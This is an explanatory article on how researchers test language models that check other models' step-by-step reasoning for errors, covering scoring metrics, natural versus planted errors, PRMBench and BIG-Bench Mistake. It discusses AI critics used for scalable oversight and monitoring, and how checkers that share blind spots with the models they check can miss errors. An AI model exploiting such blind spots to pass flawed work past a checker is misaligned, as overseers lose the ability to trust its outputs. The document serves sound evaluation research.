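# Testing a model's error detection on reasoning written by weaker models or altered by rules

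## What is measured when a model checks another system's reasoning?

A language model can write out the reasoning behind an answer, and a second model can check that reasoning for mistakes. Such checking is now routine. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists its main uses: grading benchmarks, filtering training data, supplying the reward signal during training and monitoring deployed systems. Developers use models for this work because they are cheaper, faster and available in greater numbers than human annotators.

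Researchers test how well a model checks reasoning by giving it reasoning with known mistakes and counting how many it finds. A *trace* is the written chain of steps that leads to an answer, and a step is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. The *checker* is the model under test. The *source* is whatever produced the flawed trace, which may be another model, a fixed rule, or a person who edited a correct solution.

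The checker receives only text, and a reasoning trace may not match the computation that led to the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) explicitly decline to treat the trace as a faithful record of that computation. These tests therefore measure how well the checker judges whether the written argument is sound.

### Three tasks on one solution

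Take an invented problem. Mia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 6 notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 30 = 43 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 43 = 7 dollars.

The third step is wrong. The total is 42 dollars and the change is 8.

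The simplest task is to judge the whole solution, which the checker should reject in this example. But the tester has to decide what makes a solution correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the final answer with the known one. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test set of competition mathematics, counts a solution as flawed if any step is wrong. The two rules give the same verdict on Mia's change. They would give different verdicts if the model had made another error in step 4 and written 50 − 43 = 8, because the answer would then be right but the reasoning would still be wrong.

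On hard problems, model solutions that reach the right answer often contain a wrong step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts read solutions that ended in the right answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those from the hardest, olympiad-level set.

A model's verdict on a whole solution may also depend very little on the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) changed one number in the middle of correct solutions but kept the final answer. Three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the edited solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. For two of the three judges, rejections rose sharply only when the final answer was wrong.

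The second task is to judge every step. Steps 1 and 2 are correct and step 3 is wrong, but step 4 correctly subtracts from a wrong total. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps ambiguous. Pandit and colleagues are stricter and mark any step derived from a mistake as wrong. A checker that follows one convention loses points under the other even if it understood every step.

First-error location avoids that disagreement by having the checker name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, a solution has steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, and the checker returns the index of the first wrong step, from 0 to n − 1, or −1 if there are no errors. Because the count starts at zero, the correct output for Mia's change is 2.

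Only an exact match earns credit. A checker that works out the answer, gets 8, and blames the last line for stating 7 passes the first task but fails this one. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) replaced one step in each of 450 correct traces with a step that did not follow. Three judge models reported an error in 88% to 94% of the traces but named the right step in only 56% to 68%.

A tester can give any of these tasks to a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, or to a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a trace. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) contrasts process reward models with outcome reward models, which score only the final result. To get a verdict from step scores, the tester sets a threshold and rejects any step that scores below it.

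### How testers score a checker

Two rates carry most of the information. The *detection rate*, D, is the share of flawed traces or steps that the checker rejects. A *false alarm* is a correct trace or step that the checker rejects. If A is the share of correct items that the checker accepts, the false alarm rate is 1 − A. Two summary scores combine them:

- Balanced accuracy = (D + A) / 2
- Balanced F1 = 2DA / (D + A), the harmonic mean of D and A

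Some invented counts show why a single plain percentage won't do. Suppose a test holds 100 traces, 80 flawed and 20 correct.

| Checker | Flawed traces rejected (of 80) | Correct traces rejected (of 20) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Suspicious | 76 | 12 | 84% | 67.5% | 56.3% |
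| Careful | 60 | 4 | 76% | 77.5% | 77.4% |

The checker that rejects every trace scores higher on plain accuracy than the careful one, without reading any of them. Its perfect detection rate is worthless because it also flags every correct trace. Its balanced accuracy is no better than a coin flip's, and its balanced F1 is zero. Zheng and colleagues chose balanced F1, a harmonic mean, because it penalises both checkers that are too critical and checkers that cannot find errors.

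BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of annotated reasoning traces introduced in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), has this problem. About 85% of the traces used for scoring end in a wrong answer, so a model that rejects every trace scores 78 on the paper's weighted F1.

The open model Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite failure in a test by Pandit and colleagues. On locating the first error, it had a balanced accuracy of 49.44, which looks like guessing, and a balanced F1 of 2.50. Weak checkers in this test tended to accept nearly everything, so to get those two scores the model must have passed about 98% of the correct traces and located the error in little more than 1% of the flawed ones.

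False alarms can also reverse a ranking, so a detection rate is nearly uninterpretable without the false alarm rate. When Mittal and Arike asked their judges about single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, 94.7%, but it also rejected 29.6% of correct steps. OpenAI's o4-mini detected 92.0% of errors with 10.4% false alarms. That gives DeepSeek-V3.1 a balanced F1 of about 81 and o4-mini about 91. The same judges did much worse when asked to search whole traces for an error, raising false alarms on 40% to 55% of correct traces.

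For first-error location, D becomes the share of flawed traces in which the checker names exactly the right step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) calls this "Error Accuracy" and takes its harmonic mean with the share of correct traces judged free of errors. Random guessing also scores differently, so scores from different tasks shouldn't be compared directly. On a four-step trace, a checker that picks at random among the five possible outputs (one for each step and one for "no error") scores 20, while a coin flip on whether the whole solution is correct would score 50.

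Papers in this literature don't use terms consistently. Mittal and Arike use "false positive" for a correct step that the judge flags, while *SLMJury* (2026) uses it for the opposite mistake, a wrong solution that the judge accepts. Zhou and colleagues call the detection rate the "true negative rate". "F1" can also be misread, because ordinary F1 uses precision and so changes with the proportion of flawed traces in the test, while balanced F1 doesn't, since it calculates its rates separately for flawed and correct traces.

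### Where the mistakes come from

A *natural error* is a mistake that a model made while trying to solve the problem. That model may be weaker than the checker or about as strong. *Exposing the Achilles' Heel* (Singh, Nambi and Vineet, 2025) collected wrong solutions from three small models and had GPT-4o and other large models check them. Pandit and colleagues took their traces from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and used the same three models as checkers. Each model therefore sometimes checked its *own errors*, meaning natural errors that it made itself.

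A *planted error* is a mistake that someone has deliberately put into a correct trace. There are several ways to do it:

- A *rule-based edit* comes from a fixed program. The one used by Taşaltı and colleagues shifts a number by one or two, swaps two of its digits, or changes a single digit.
- A *model-written edit* comes from a language model told to spoil the solution. Mittal and Arike gave a model one correct step and the step before it, and asked for a plausible rewrite that did not follow.
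- A human editor can do the same work by hand. Experts wrote flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions for Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, and people inserted bugs into code to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's code-reviewing model of 2024.

The source of an error can affect how a checker detects it. A rule applied to a correct solution of Mia's problem might change 42 to 43 in step 3 but leave step 4 as 50 − 42 = 8. A checker could then notice that the two steps contradict each other without doing any addition. A model that misadded would probably have carried 43 into step 4, as in the original example, and the checker would have to redo the addition to find the mistake.

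### Why testers borrow mistakes

The direct way to test a checker is to use natural errors from a model as strong as the ones it will check, but this is mostly impractical.

Strong models rarely fail on problems with known answers. Pandit and colleagues cite a score above 96.5% for GPT-5 Pro on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At a failure rate of 3.5%, a tester needs nearly 2,900 attempts to collect 100 flawed reasoning traces, and those would probably cluster on a few hard problems. Tyen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which Google's PaLM 2, the model that wrote their traces, was already known to do badly.

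Models make many errors on harder problems. Of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 in *Hard2Verify*, only 4 were correct throughout. But most of these problems require an open-ended argument, so a qualified person has to read every line rather than just match a short final answer. Labelling 1,860 steps in 200 traces took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per trace.

Even experts often disagree about where a reasoning trace first goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave reference solutions to annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, and kept a trace only when three of at most five annotators agreed on the first error. They discarded about 30% of the traces, nearly all for lack of agreement. The remaining traces probably over-represent mistakes that are easy to locate.

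Whoever plants an error knows which step changed, so the error is already labeled. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* uses the position of the edit as the first-error label for its medical traces. The unedited original serves as a matched correct item, so the same problems can be used to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Lim and colleagues, who were testing human readers, planted errors because they needed known locations in six formats and could not control where natural errors would occur. Ready-made alternatives are scarce, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports very few datasets for testing the detection of reasoning defects.

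### Whether the score carries over

A tester wants to know the checker's detection rate on the errors it will meet in use. Those errors often come from a model as strong as the checker, and sometimes from the checker itself. A score on errors made by weaker models or introduced by rules is a good estimate of that rate only if they are about as hard to find as the errors met in use.

This matters for *scalable oversight*, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer easily verify, because many proposals for it rely on AI critics to point out errors to a human or model judge. If we know only that a critic catches obvious mistakes, its finding no errors in a strong model's argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

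There is good reason to doubt that errors from different sources are equally hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers catch the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones. Planted errors can also be easier to catch than a model's own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests software that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. The experimenters planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers. The software withheld every planted error of the four kinds covered by fixed checks, and 70% to 90% of those that depended on a judge model. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. The planted errors were all of kinds on the software's checklist, which probably explains part of the gap.

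Planted errors aren't always easier to detect than errors a model makes. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 94% on small models' mistakes and 80% on rule-based edits. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because only the rule-based set included correct traces, on which a false alarm could occur. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that weaker models' mistakes and rule-based edits overstate a checker's ability by the same amount, or at all.

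A checker can also share blind spots with the model it checks, which complicates what a test measures. Gorbett and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept 10% and 5% of them. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better model accepts only false claims that the other also accepts, this rises to 5%, ten times as high, although each model's accuracy is unchanged. A test built on a third party's mistakes cannot distinguish between these two situations.

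## How are the flawed traces made and labelled?

Natural errors are realistic, but someone has to find them. A tester who plants an error knows where it is, but still has to make sure the new step is wrong and decide what to do with the steps after it.

### Collecting natural errors and marking them

The tester picks problems that a model often gets wrong, samples solutions and has people mark the first wrong step, as Tyen and colleagues did for BIG-Bench Mistake. Marking accounts for nearly all of the cost. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), who introduced an early set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning in *ROSCOE*, found that anonymous crowd workers struggled to label traces accurately even at more than 30 dollars an hour. Their expert annotators needed about two and a half minutes per trace, but these traces were short answers by models such as GPT-3 to school mathematics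 and reading questions. The competition solutions in *Hard2Verify* took roughly sixty times as long. The method therefore costs much more when the problems are hard enough for strong models to get wrong.

Human labels also contain mistakes. In PRM800K, a large collection of mathematical solutions, people marked each step as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that these annotators only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That is a worst case, since 75% was the minimum for an annotator, not the average.

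Math-Shepherd, another training set, uses sampling instead of an annotator. A model is given a solution up to a certain step and finishes it several times. The share of these attempts that reach the right answer determines the step's label. Pisano and Navigli object that this takes a lot of computation and measures whether a step is useful rather than correct. A wrong step can get a good label if the model recovers from it, and a correct step can get a bad label if the model fails later.

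### Editing a correct trace by rule

One of the simplest rules changes a single number. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct traces by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on arithmetic word problems and usually shifted one number by a random nonzero amount between −3 and +3. They then cut the trace off at the altered number, had the same model continue it, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. This measures recovery, not detection, because the model's task was to finish the solution without being asked to judge it.

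A random edit takes almost no effort to make, but it may not change the final answer. Yee and colleagues therefore checked by hand that each altered number would change the answer if the model carried on from it. They had already removed traces with invalid reasoning, also by hand. All three models recovered more often when a number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high, so the size of the edit probably affects how difficult the test is.

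Golovneva and colleagues had a wider range of rules, twelve in all, which they applied to half of the reference solutions in six datasets. Eight of them work on any kind of reasoning:

- repeat a step, or remove one
- shuffle all the steps, or swap two of them
- negate a step
- insert a step from a different solution
- damage the grammar of a step
- replace a name.

The other four are for mathematics. They shuffle all the numbers, shuffle all the operations, replace one number or replace one operation.

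The label records only whether a rule altered the trace. It doesn't identify the altered step, and an altered trace isn't always wrong. In the example of Mia's change, if the first two steps are swapped, the solution calculates the cost of the notebooks before the cost of the pens. It is still correct but would be labelled as altered. A repeated step or a grammatical slip doesn't make an argument unsound either.

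Rule-made edits also follow regular patterns, which can make them easy to detect. Golovneva and colleagues measured how well their scores separated altered from intact solutions with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 0 for no association and 1 for perfect separation. Their best result on each of the six rule-edited datasets was between 0.79 and 1.00. The perfect result came from a dataset on which a measure of repetition caught every duplicated step. On five datasets of natural errors marked by experts, the best results were between 0.54 and 0.82. The two groups of datasets contain different problems, and some of the scores relied on a model trained on rule-edited solutions, so the source of the errors explains at most part of this gap.

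The people who write the rules also decide how common each type of mistake is, so the mix may not match the mistakes models actually make. Four of the twelve rules scramble numbers or operations, but in 200 model solutions to grade-school problems, the expert annotators found calculation errors in 7 and missing steps in 81.

### Deriving labels from planning problems

A program can label steps exactly if it can compute each step's consequences. Pisano and Navigli use planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language that specifies a starting state, the possible actions and a goal. A solution is a sequence of actions, and each action counts as one reasoning step.

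At each state the program samples several random actions, grades them and translates them into sentences. Next it calls a planner, an algorithm that is guaranteed to find a shortest solution, and takes the first action of that solution. It then repeats the procedure from the new state until it reaches the goal. The grades are:

| Grade | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | The action is impossible in this state | 0 |
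| Dead end | The goal can no longer be reached | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | The best plan from here returns to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | The action is valid but belongs to no optimal plan | 0.75 |
| Optimal | The action belongs to an optimal plan | 1 |

One of the domains is Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Walking through a wall is non-executable, and pushing a box into a corner with no target is usually a dead end, because the player can't pull it out.

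This procedure used ordinary processors and no language model. It produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems, more than 500 times as many steps as in *Hard2Verify*.

Pisano and Navigli built the collection to train process reward models, and it has drawbacks as a test of error detection. A program wrote the steps, so neither the wording nor the mistakes come from a model. The program grades each bad action, drops it and continues from the optimal one, so no trace builds on a mistake. A tester would also have to decide which grades count as wrong, since a suboptimal action is still legal.

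### Asking a model to plant the mistake

A language model can rewrite a solution in fluent prose and insert mistakes that are hard to express as a rule, such as using a formula where it doesn't apply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, built a test set called EIC-Math this way. They gave GPT-4 a correct solution, one of nine error types, a rule for producing that type and some worked examples. For a calculation error, GPT-4 had to change only the result of one calculation. In their example, a man spends 168 minutes on three trips, and the altered solution gives the average as 55 minutes instead of 56. Other types include miscounting, misquoting a number from the question, converting units wrongly and leaving out a step.

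The set has 1,800 cases, 100 for each error type in each of two collections of word problems. Three evaluators read 180 of them and found that 92.5% met the requirements. GPT-4's overall score depends on the mix of error types. Averaged over four tasks, it reported an error in 68% of the solutions with a calculation error and in at least 93% of those with any other type. All 1,800 cases are flawed, so these percentages don't show how often a model reports an error in a correct solution. When Li and colleagues asked for the first wrong step, Llama 2 7B reported errors in 91% of the grade-school cases but identified the right step in only 18%.

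Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, used the same recipe on a larger scale to test process reward models and general-purpose checkers. They started from PRM800K solutions whose steps were all marked correct and had GPT-4o alter them. The result is 6,216 traces with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories. Each category is named after the ability it is meant to test:

| Category | What is in the trace | Traces | Human score |
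|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | 758 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 | 81.7 |
| Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts established facts | 757 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | A step that conflicts with another step | 758 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 757 | 81.3 |
| Confidence invariance | A false claim stated with great confidence | 757 | 86.1 |
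| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise | 756 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered claim that looks right | 750 | 82.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | No error (different correct solutions to one problem) | 165 | 96.2 |

The correct solutions in the last category come from another model, QwQ. For the other eight categories, GPT-4o is prompted to return the altered solution, a list of the steps it changed, a list of the steps that are now wrong, and a reason. The step labels are therefore GPT-4o's own account of what it did.

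To check quality, Song and colleagues first discarded outputs that lacked the required structure. Five volunteers with at least the equivalent of a bachelor's degree then checked 10% of the traces. They answered two yes-or-no questions about each trace: whether the altered solution was plausible and wrong in the intended way, and whether it really differed from the original. More than 92% passed on the first question and more than 98% on the second. Neither question covered whether every step had the right label.

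Three volunteers marked 50 traces from each category to provide the human scores. Their overall score was 83.8, against 68.8 for the best models tested at the time. Each score is the average of ordinary F1 on correct steps and ordinary F1 on wrong steps, so these scores aren't comparable with balanced F1.

PRMBench also shows some typical defects of model-written edits. One example in the paper has a step that begins "Incorrectly substitute", which reveals the mistake. In another, the solution reaches the right answer, 1,250, then changes it to 12,500 "after a closer look". A model that had made these mistakes itself would be unlikely to describe them this way. If such wording is common in the set, the scores partly measure how well a checker notices it.

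The redundancy category has a different problem, because a repeated step can be true. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, rejected 64.1% of the steps labelled wrong in the confidence category but only 5.4% of those in the redundancy category. The difference probably has less to do with the model's ability to find mistakes than with what the categories count as a mistake, since a model trained to score correctness is unlikely to reject a calculation for appearing twice.

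Later projects also use models for quality control. In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o confirmed that the steps of the source solutions were correct, then planted errors of 20 types. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told which type to expect, accepted 92.7% of the altered traces, leaving 2,995. On a 10% sample, its verdicts matched those of human volunteers 93.3% of the time. This requires less human work, but it removes any trace in which Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't recognise the planted error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the checkers tested on the set, so this filtering may have given it an advantage.

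### Leaving the later steps alone or rewriting them

The choice that most affects realism is what to do with the steps after the mistake. Take another invented problem. A baker makes 6 trays of 15 rolls, sells 54 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags are there? The tester plants an error in the first step:

| Step | Correct trace | Unrepaired error | Carried-through error |
|---|---|---|---|
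| 1. Rolls baked | 6 × 15 = 90 | 6 × 15 = **93** | 6 × 15 = **93** |
| 2. Rolls left | 90 − 54 = 36 | 90 − 54 = 36 | **93** − 54 = **39** |
| 3. Bags | 36 ÷ 3 = 12 | 36 ÷ 3 = 12 | **39** ÷ 3 = **13** |

As with Mia's change, the unrepaired error makes the trace contradict itself, and a checker can detect this just by comparing 93 with 90. It still has to do the multiplication to identify which step is wrong, because the same mismatch would appear if step 1 were correct and step 2 had miscopied its result. When the error is carried through, the later steps are consistent with step 1, and the only false equation is 6 × 15 = 93.

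Unrepaired errors aren't easier for every checker to catch, though. They leave the final answer right, so a checker that mostly looks at the answer will accept the trace. This is probably why the judges tested by Taşaltı and colleagues accepted nearly all solutions with one altered number in the middle. An error carried through the later steps produces a wrong answer, which a checker can discover by solving the problem itself, even if it can't locate the error.

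Yee and colleagues compared related cases with GPT-4, though again by measuring recovery. GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number had already appeared correctly in the trace or the question, so that the text contradicted itself. It recovered less often when the number was the fresh result of a calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice, as it would if a model had made the mistake and then relied on it. These results suggest that a contradiction helps a model notice an error and that repetition makes the error harder to notice.

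The recipes differ in whether later steps are changed to match the error. Replacing one random number, as in ROSCOE, leaves the later steps as they were. Rewriting them requires following the argument, which is a good reason to use a model. In EIC-Math, GPT-4 was instructed to change any later step that used the altered result. PRMBench contains both kinds of trace. In one example, GPT-4o adds an invented 10% transaction fee to a currency conversion and carries it through to a final answer of 1,375 dollars. The example that ends in 12,500 still has the correct 1,250 a few lines earlier.

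Rewriting doesn't guarantee a believable mistake. When GPT-4 deletes the first step of a solution for EIC-Math, later steps should replace the missing result with a number from the question, using the largest one if the deleted step combined several. Under this rule, GPT-4 would delete 6 × 15 from the baker's problem and continue with 15 − 54 = −39, arriving at −13 bags. A capable model would be unlikely to make that mistake, and any checker should find it.

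### Which later steps count as wrong

If a test scores every step, its makers need a rule for labelling steps that carry through an earlier mistake. In the baker's problem, 93 − 54 = 39 is correct arithmetic but gives the wrong number of rolls. Under the strict convention of Pandit and colleagues, this step is wrong. Golovneva and colleagues told their annotators to look for arithmetic errors in each step in isolation, so under their instructions it is correct.

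The choice of convention can lower a checker's score by many points. Suppose the checker judges steps in isolation, but the test counts inherited mistakes as wrong. On the carried-through trace, it rejects step 1 and accepts steps 2 and 3, so it finds one of three wrong steps. If every flawed trace looked like this one and the checker made no mistakes elsewhere, it would have a detection rate of 33% and a balanced F1 of 50%.

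In PRMBench, GPT-4o decides case by case which steps to label as wrong. The average trace has 13.4 steps and its first error is at about step 8, so between six and seven steps remain, counting the error itself. On average, only 2.1 steps are labelled as wrong. Some of the unlabelled later steps won't depend on the mistake, but it seems unlikely that most are independent of it. Yet in at least one printed example, GPT-4o labelled eight consecutive steps as wrong. A checker can't learn a consistent convention for labelling the steps after an error from these labels.

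### How wrong labels limit the score

If some labels are wrong, a perfect checker can't get a perfect score. Let *e* be the share of items labelled flawed that are actually sound, and *c* the share labelled correct that actually contain a mistake. A perfect checker accepts the first group and rejects the second, and loses points for both. Its detection rate is 1 − *e*, it accepts a share 1 − *c* of the items labelled correct, and so:

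Balanced F1 of a perfect checker = 2(1 − *e*)(1 − *c*) / (2 − *e* − *c*)

If 8% of the supposedly flawed items are sound and all the other labels are right, the limit on a checker's score is 95.8%. If 8% of the labels are wrong for both the supposedly flawed and the supposedly sound items, the limit is 92%. Two checkers that both score close to the limit may differ only in how they handle the bad labels.

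The 8% from PRMBench's human check doesn't measure *e*. A trace could fail that check because the mistake was implausible or belonged to a different category, and it could pass with several steps mislabelled. One of PRMBench's published examples shows how steps can be mislabelled. The problem asks for a product of sines, but the altered solution uses the formula for a sum of sines. GPT-4o labelled steps 8 to 15 as wrong, although step 9 states the formula, which is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. Step 14 correctly notes that none of this helps to compute the product.

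Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking agreed with 10 of the 16 labels in this example. In three of the six disagreements, it had accepted one of these true statements. GPT-4o, which had written the labels, agreed with 15. This shows that a checker can gain points by sharing the labeller's judgement about what counts as an error, even where that judgement is doubtful. One example can't establish that GPT-4o had an advantage across the whole set.

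The human score of 83.8 is therefore hard to interpret. The volunteers may have missed real mistakes, or they may have been right where the labels were wrong. They may also have applied a different standard to redundant steps, where their score was lowest. Someone would have to decide who was right in each disagreement to find out how much of the missing 16 points a better checker could recover.

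## How well do models find a weaker model's mistakes?

The best-known answer is that language models "cannot find reasoning errors", from the title of the 2023 paper in which Tyen and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Mistake. Their best checker, GPT-4, gave the right output for 52.87% of the traces across five tasks. By 2026, OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92% on the same tasks. Models improved a great deal in those years, but part of the difference comes from how the testers asked the question.

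### The traces in BIG-Bench Mistake

Earlier work had found that models asked to correct their own reasoning often turn right answers into wrong ones. To find out why, Tyen and colleagues tested finding a mistake and correcting it separately. They had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, write 2,186 traces on five kinds of puzzle:

- word sorting, which means putting a list of words in alphabetical order
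- tracking shuffled objects, where people swap things and the solver says who ends up with what
- logical deduction, which means working out the order of several objects from clues
- multistep arithmetic
- Dyck languages, where the solver adds the missing closing brackets to a sequence.

Besides PaLM 2's poor record on these puzzles, the researchers chose them because the mistakes are clear-cut and take no special knowledge to spot.

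For each of the first four tasks, the researchers picked 255 traces with a wrong answer and 45 with a right one. This mix yielded the most mistakes for the annotators' time. At least three people read each trace up to the first step they thought was wrong, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was between 0.979 and 0.998. ProcessBench's expert annotators agreed far less on mathematics. For the 986 Dyck traces, a program compared each step with the correct one.

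Many traces with right answers still contained a mistake. Annotators found mistakes in 294 of the 300 logical deduction traces, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from flawed traces. In the paper's example, a word-sorting trace leaves "hypochlorite" out of the order in step 4, which is labeled as the mistake, then puts it back and gives the correct list.

### Three ways to put the question

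Tyen and colleagues gave each checker three worked examples and asked it to locate the first error in a trace. They tried three methods. In the first, the checker read the whole trace and immediately answered with a step number, or "No" if it found no error. In the second, it judged each step in turn as correct ("Yes") or incorrect ("No"), and its first "No" counted as the location. In the third, it also judged each step in turn, but wrote out some reasoning before each verdict.

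GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the method:

| Task | Average steps | Whole trace | Each step, yes or no | Each step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 | 90.7 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7 | 67.7 | 10.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 17.1 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
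| Mean | | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

No method was best throughout. Written reasoning raised GPT-4 to 90.7% on shuffled objects and dropped it to 10.3% on logical deduction.

Two of the weaker checkers, GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM 2, accepted most traces when they judged a whole trace at once. In word sorting, GPT-3.5-Turbo found none of the 266 mistakes, and its score of 11.3% comes entirely from accepting the 34 traces without a mistake. PaLM 2 also accepted all 34 and located one mistake.

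PaLM 2 did better when it judged each step, scoring about 24% overall with or without written reasoning. But it was checking its own errors, and Tyen and colleagues warned that this probably biases the result, because they selected the traces by whether PaLM 2 got the answer right. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which hadn't written the traces, never scored above 15% overall on them. So PaLM 2's low score isn't evidence that a model has special trouble with its own errors.

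### More questions, more false alarms

Accuracy hides a large cost of the step-by-step methods. Tyen and colleagues also published separate results for traces with and without a mistake, which are enough to calculate a balanced F1. These are GPT-4's results on Dyck languages:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct traces accepted | First errors located | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 17.1 | 98.4 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
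| Each step, yes or no | 44.3 | 78.6 | 40.8 | 53.7 |
| Each step, with reasoning | 41.0 | 13.8 | 43.9 | 21.0 |

The two step-by-step methods have about the same accuracy. But with written reasoning, GPT-4 rejected 86% of the correct traces, which barely affected its accuracy because so few traces were correct.

Tyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because every additional output is another chance to report a mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct step with probability *q*, and its verdicts are independent, it accepts a correct trace of *n* steps with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At the average trace length in this task, the checker would accept 78% of correct traces if *q* were 1%, but only 13% if *q* were 8%. GPT-4's two step-by-step results are close to these figures, so a modest rise in false alarms per step could explain the sharp drop.

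### Why rejecting every trace scores 78

Tyen and colleagues also tested whether a checker's mistake finding could predict if the final answer was right. They treated any reported mistake as a prediction that the answer was wrong, and scored the predictions with a weighted F1. This score averages the F1 for the labels "wrong answer" and "right answer", weighted by how often each label occurs.

A checker that rejects every trace has a precision of 0.85 on the "wrong answer" label, because 85% of the traces are wrong, and a recall of 1, because it misses none of them. Its F1 for that label is therefore 2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) = 0.92. Its F1 for "right answer" is zero, because it never predicts that label. The average F1, weighted by each label's share of the traces, is 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.78.

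Calling every trace wrong would score 78. PaLM 2 beat that score in only one of fifteen combinations of task and method. GPT-4 beat it in ten, usually by a few points. In the Google Research blog post *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, Tyen (2024) concluded that looking for mistakes was not much better than calling every trace wrong.

### Correcting a mistake once its place is known

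The rest of the paper's title makes the more hopeful claim that models can correct errors if told where they are. To test this, the researchers cut PaLM 2's trace off before the first wrong step and had the model regenerate that step until it produced a different one, in at most eight attempts. PaLM 2 then finished the solution.

Restarting from the mistaken step fixed 44% of the wrong answers on shuffled objects and between 18% and 37% on the other tasks, so most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. It also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right. Restarting from a random step fixed only between 5% and 22% of the wrong answers, so knowing the mistake's location helped. The model only had to write a different step, so it didn't need to understand its mistake.

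Perfect mistake locations aren't available in practice, so Tyen and colleagues simulated checkers of varying accuracy. On most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the checker was right about 60% to 70% of the time. None of the 2023 checkers reached that accuracy overall. But a much smaller version of PaLM 2, trained on the labels from four tasks and tested on the fifth, beat the large version's whole-trace score on four of the five. Some training on other kinds of mistakes apparently helped more than size on those tasks. On Dyck languages, the smaller version scored 33.6%, compared with 11.0% for the large one.

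### A better prompt for the same arithmetic

Within a year, other researchers had nearly doubled GPT-4's score on the arithmetic traces without changing the model. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*, based their prompts on a theory of learning from education research. The checker works through each step in two stages:

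1. It sees the problem and the earlier steps, but not the step under test. It lists the concepts, the approach and the calculations that it expects to come next.
2. It then sees the actual step, extracts the same three things from it and compares them with its own list. A contradiction in any of the three means that the step is wrong.

GPT-4 rose from 42.67% to 83.00%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 43.33% to 85.33%.

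The educational theory probably contributed little to the result. When Jiang and colleagues removed the part about calculations, GPT-4's score fell from 90.67% to 28.00% on a quarter of the traces. Removing either of the other two parts lowered the score by little more than one point. SelfCheck, an earlier method in which the model regenerates a step and compares the two versions, also reached 81.00% without any educational theory. In both methods, the checker redoes the work itself.

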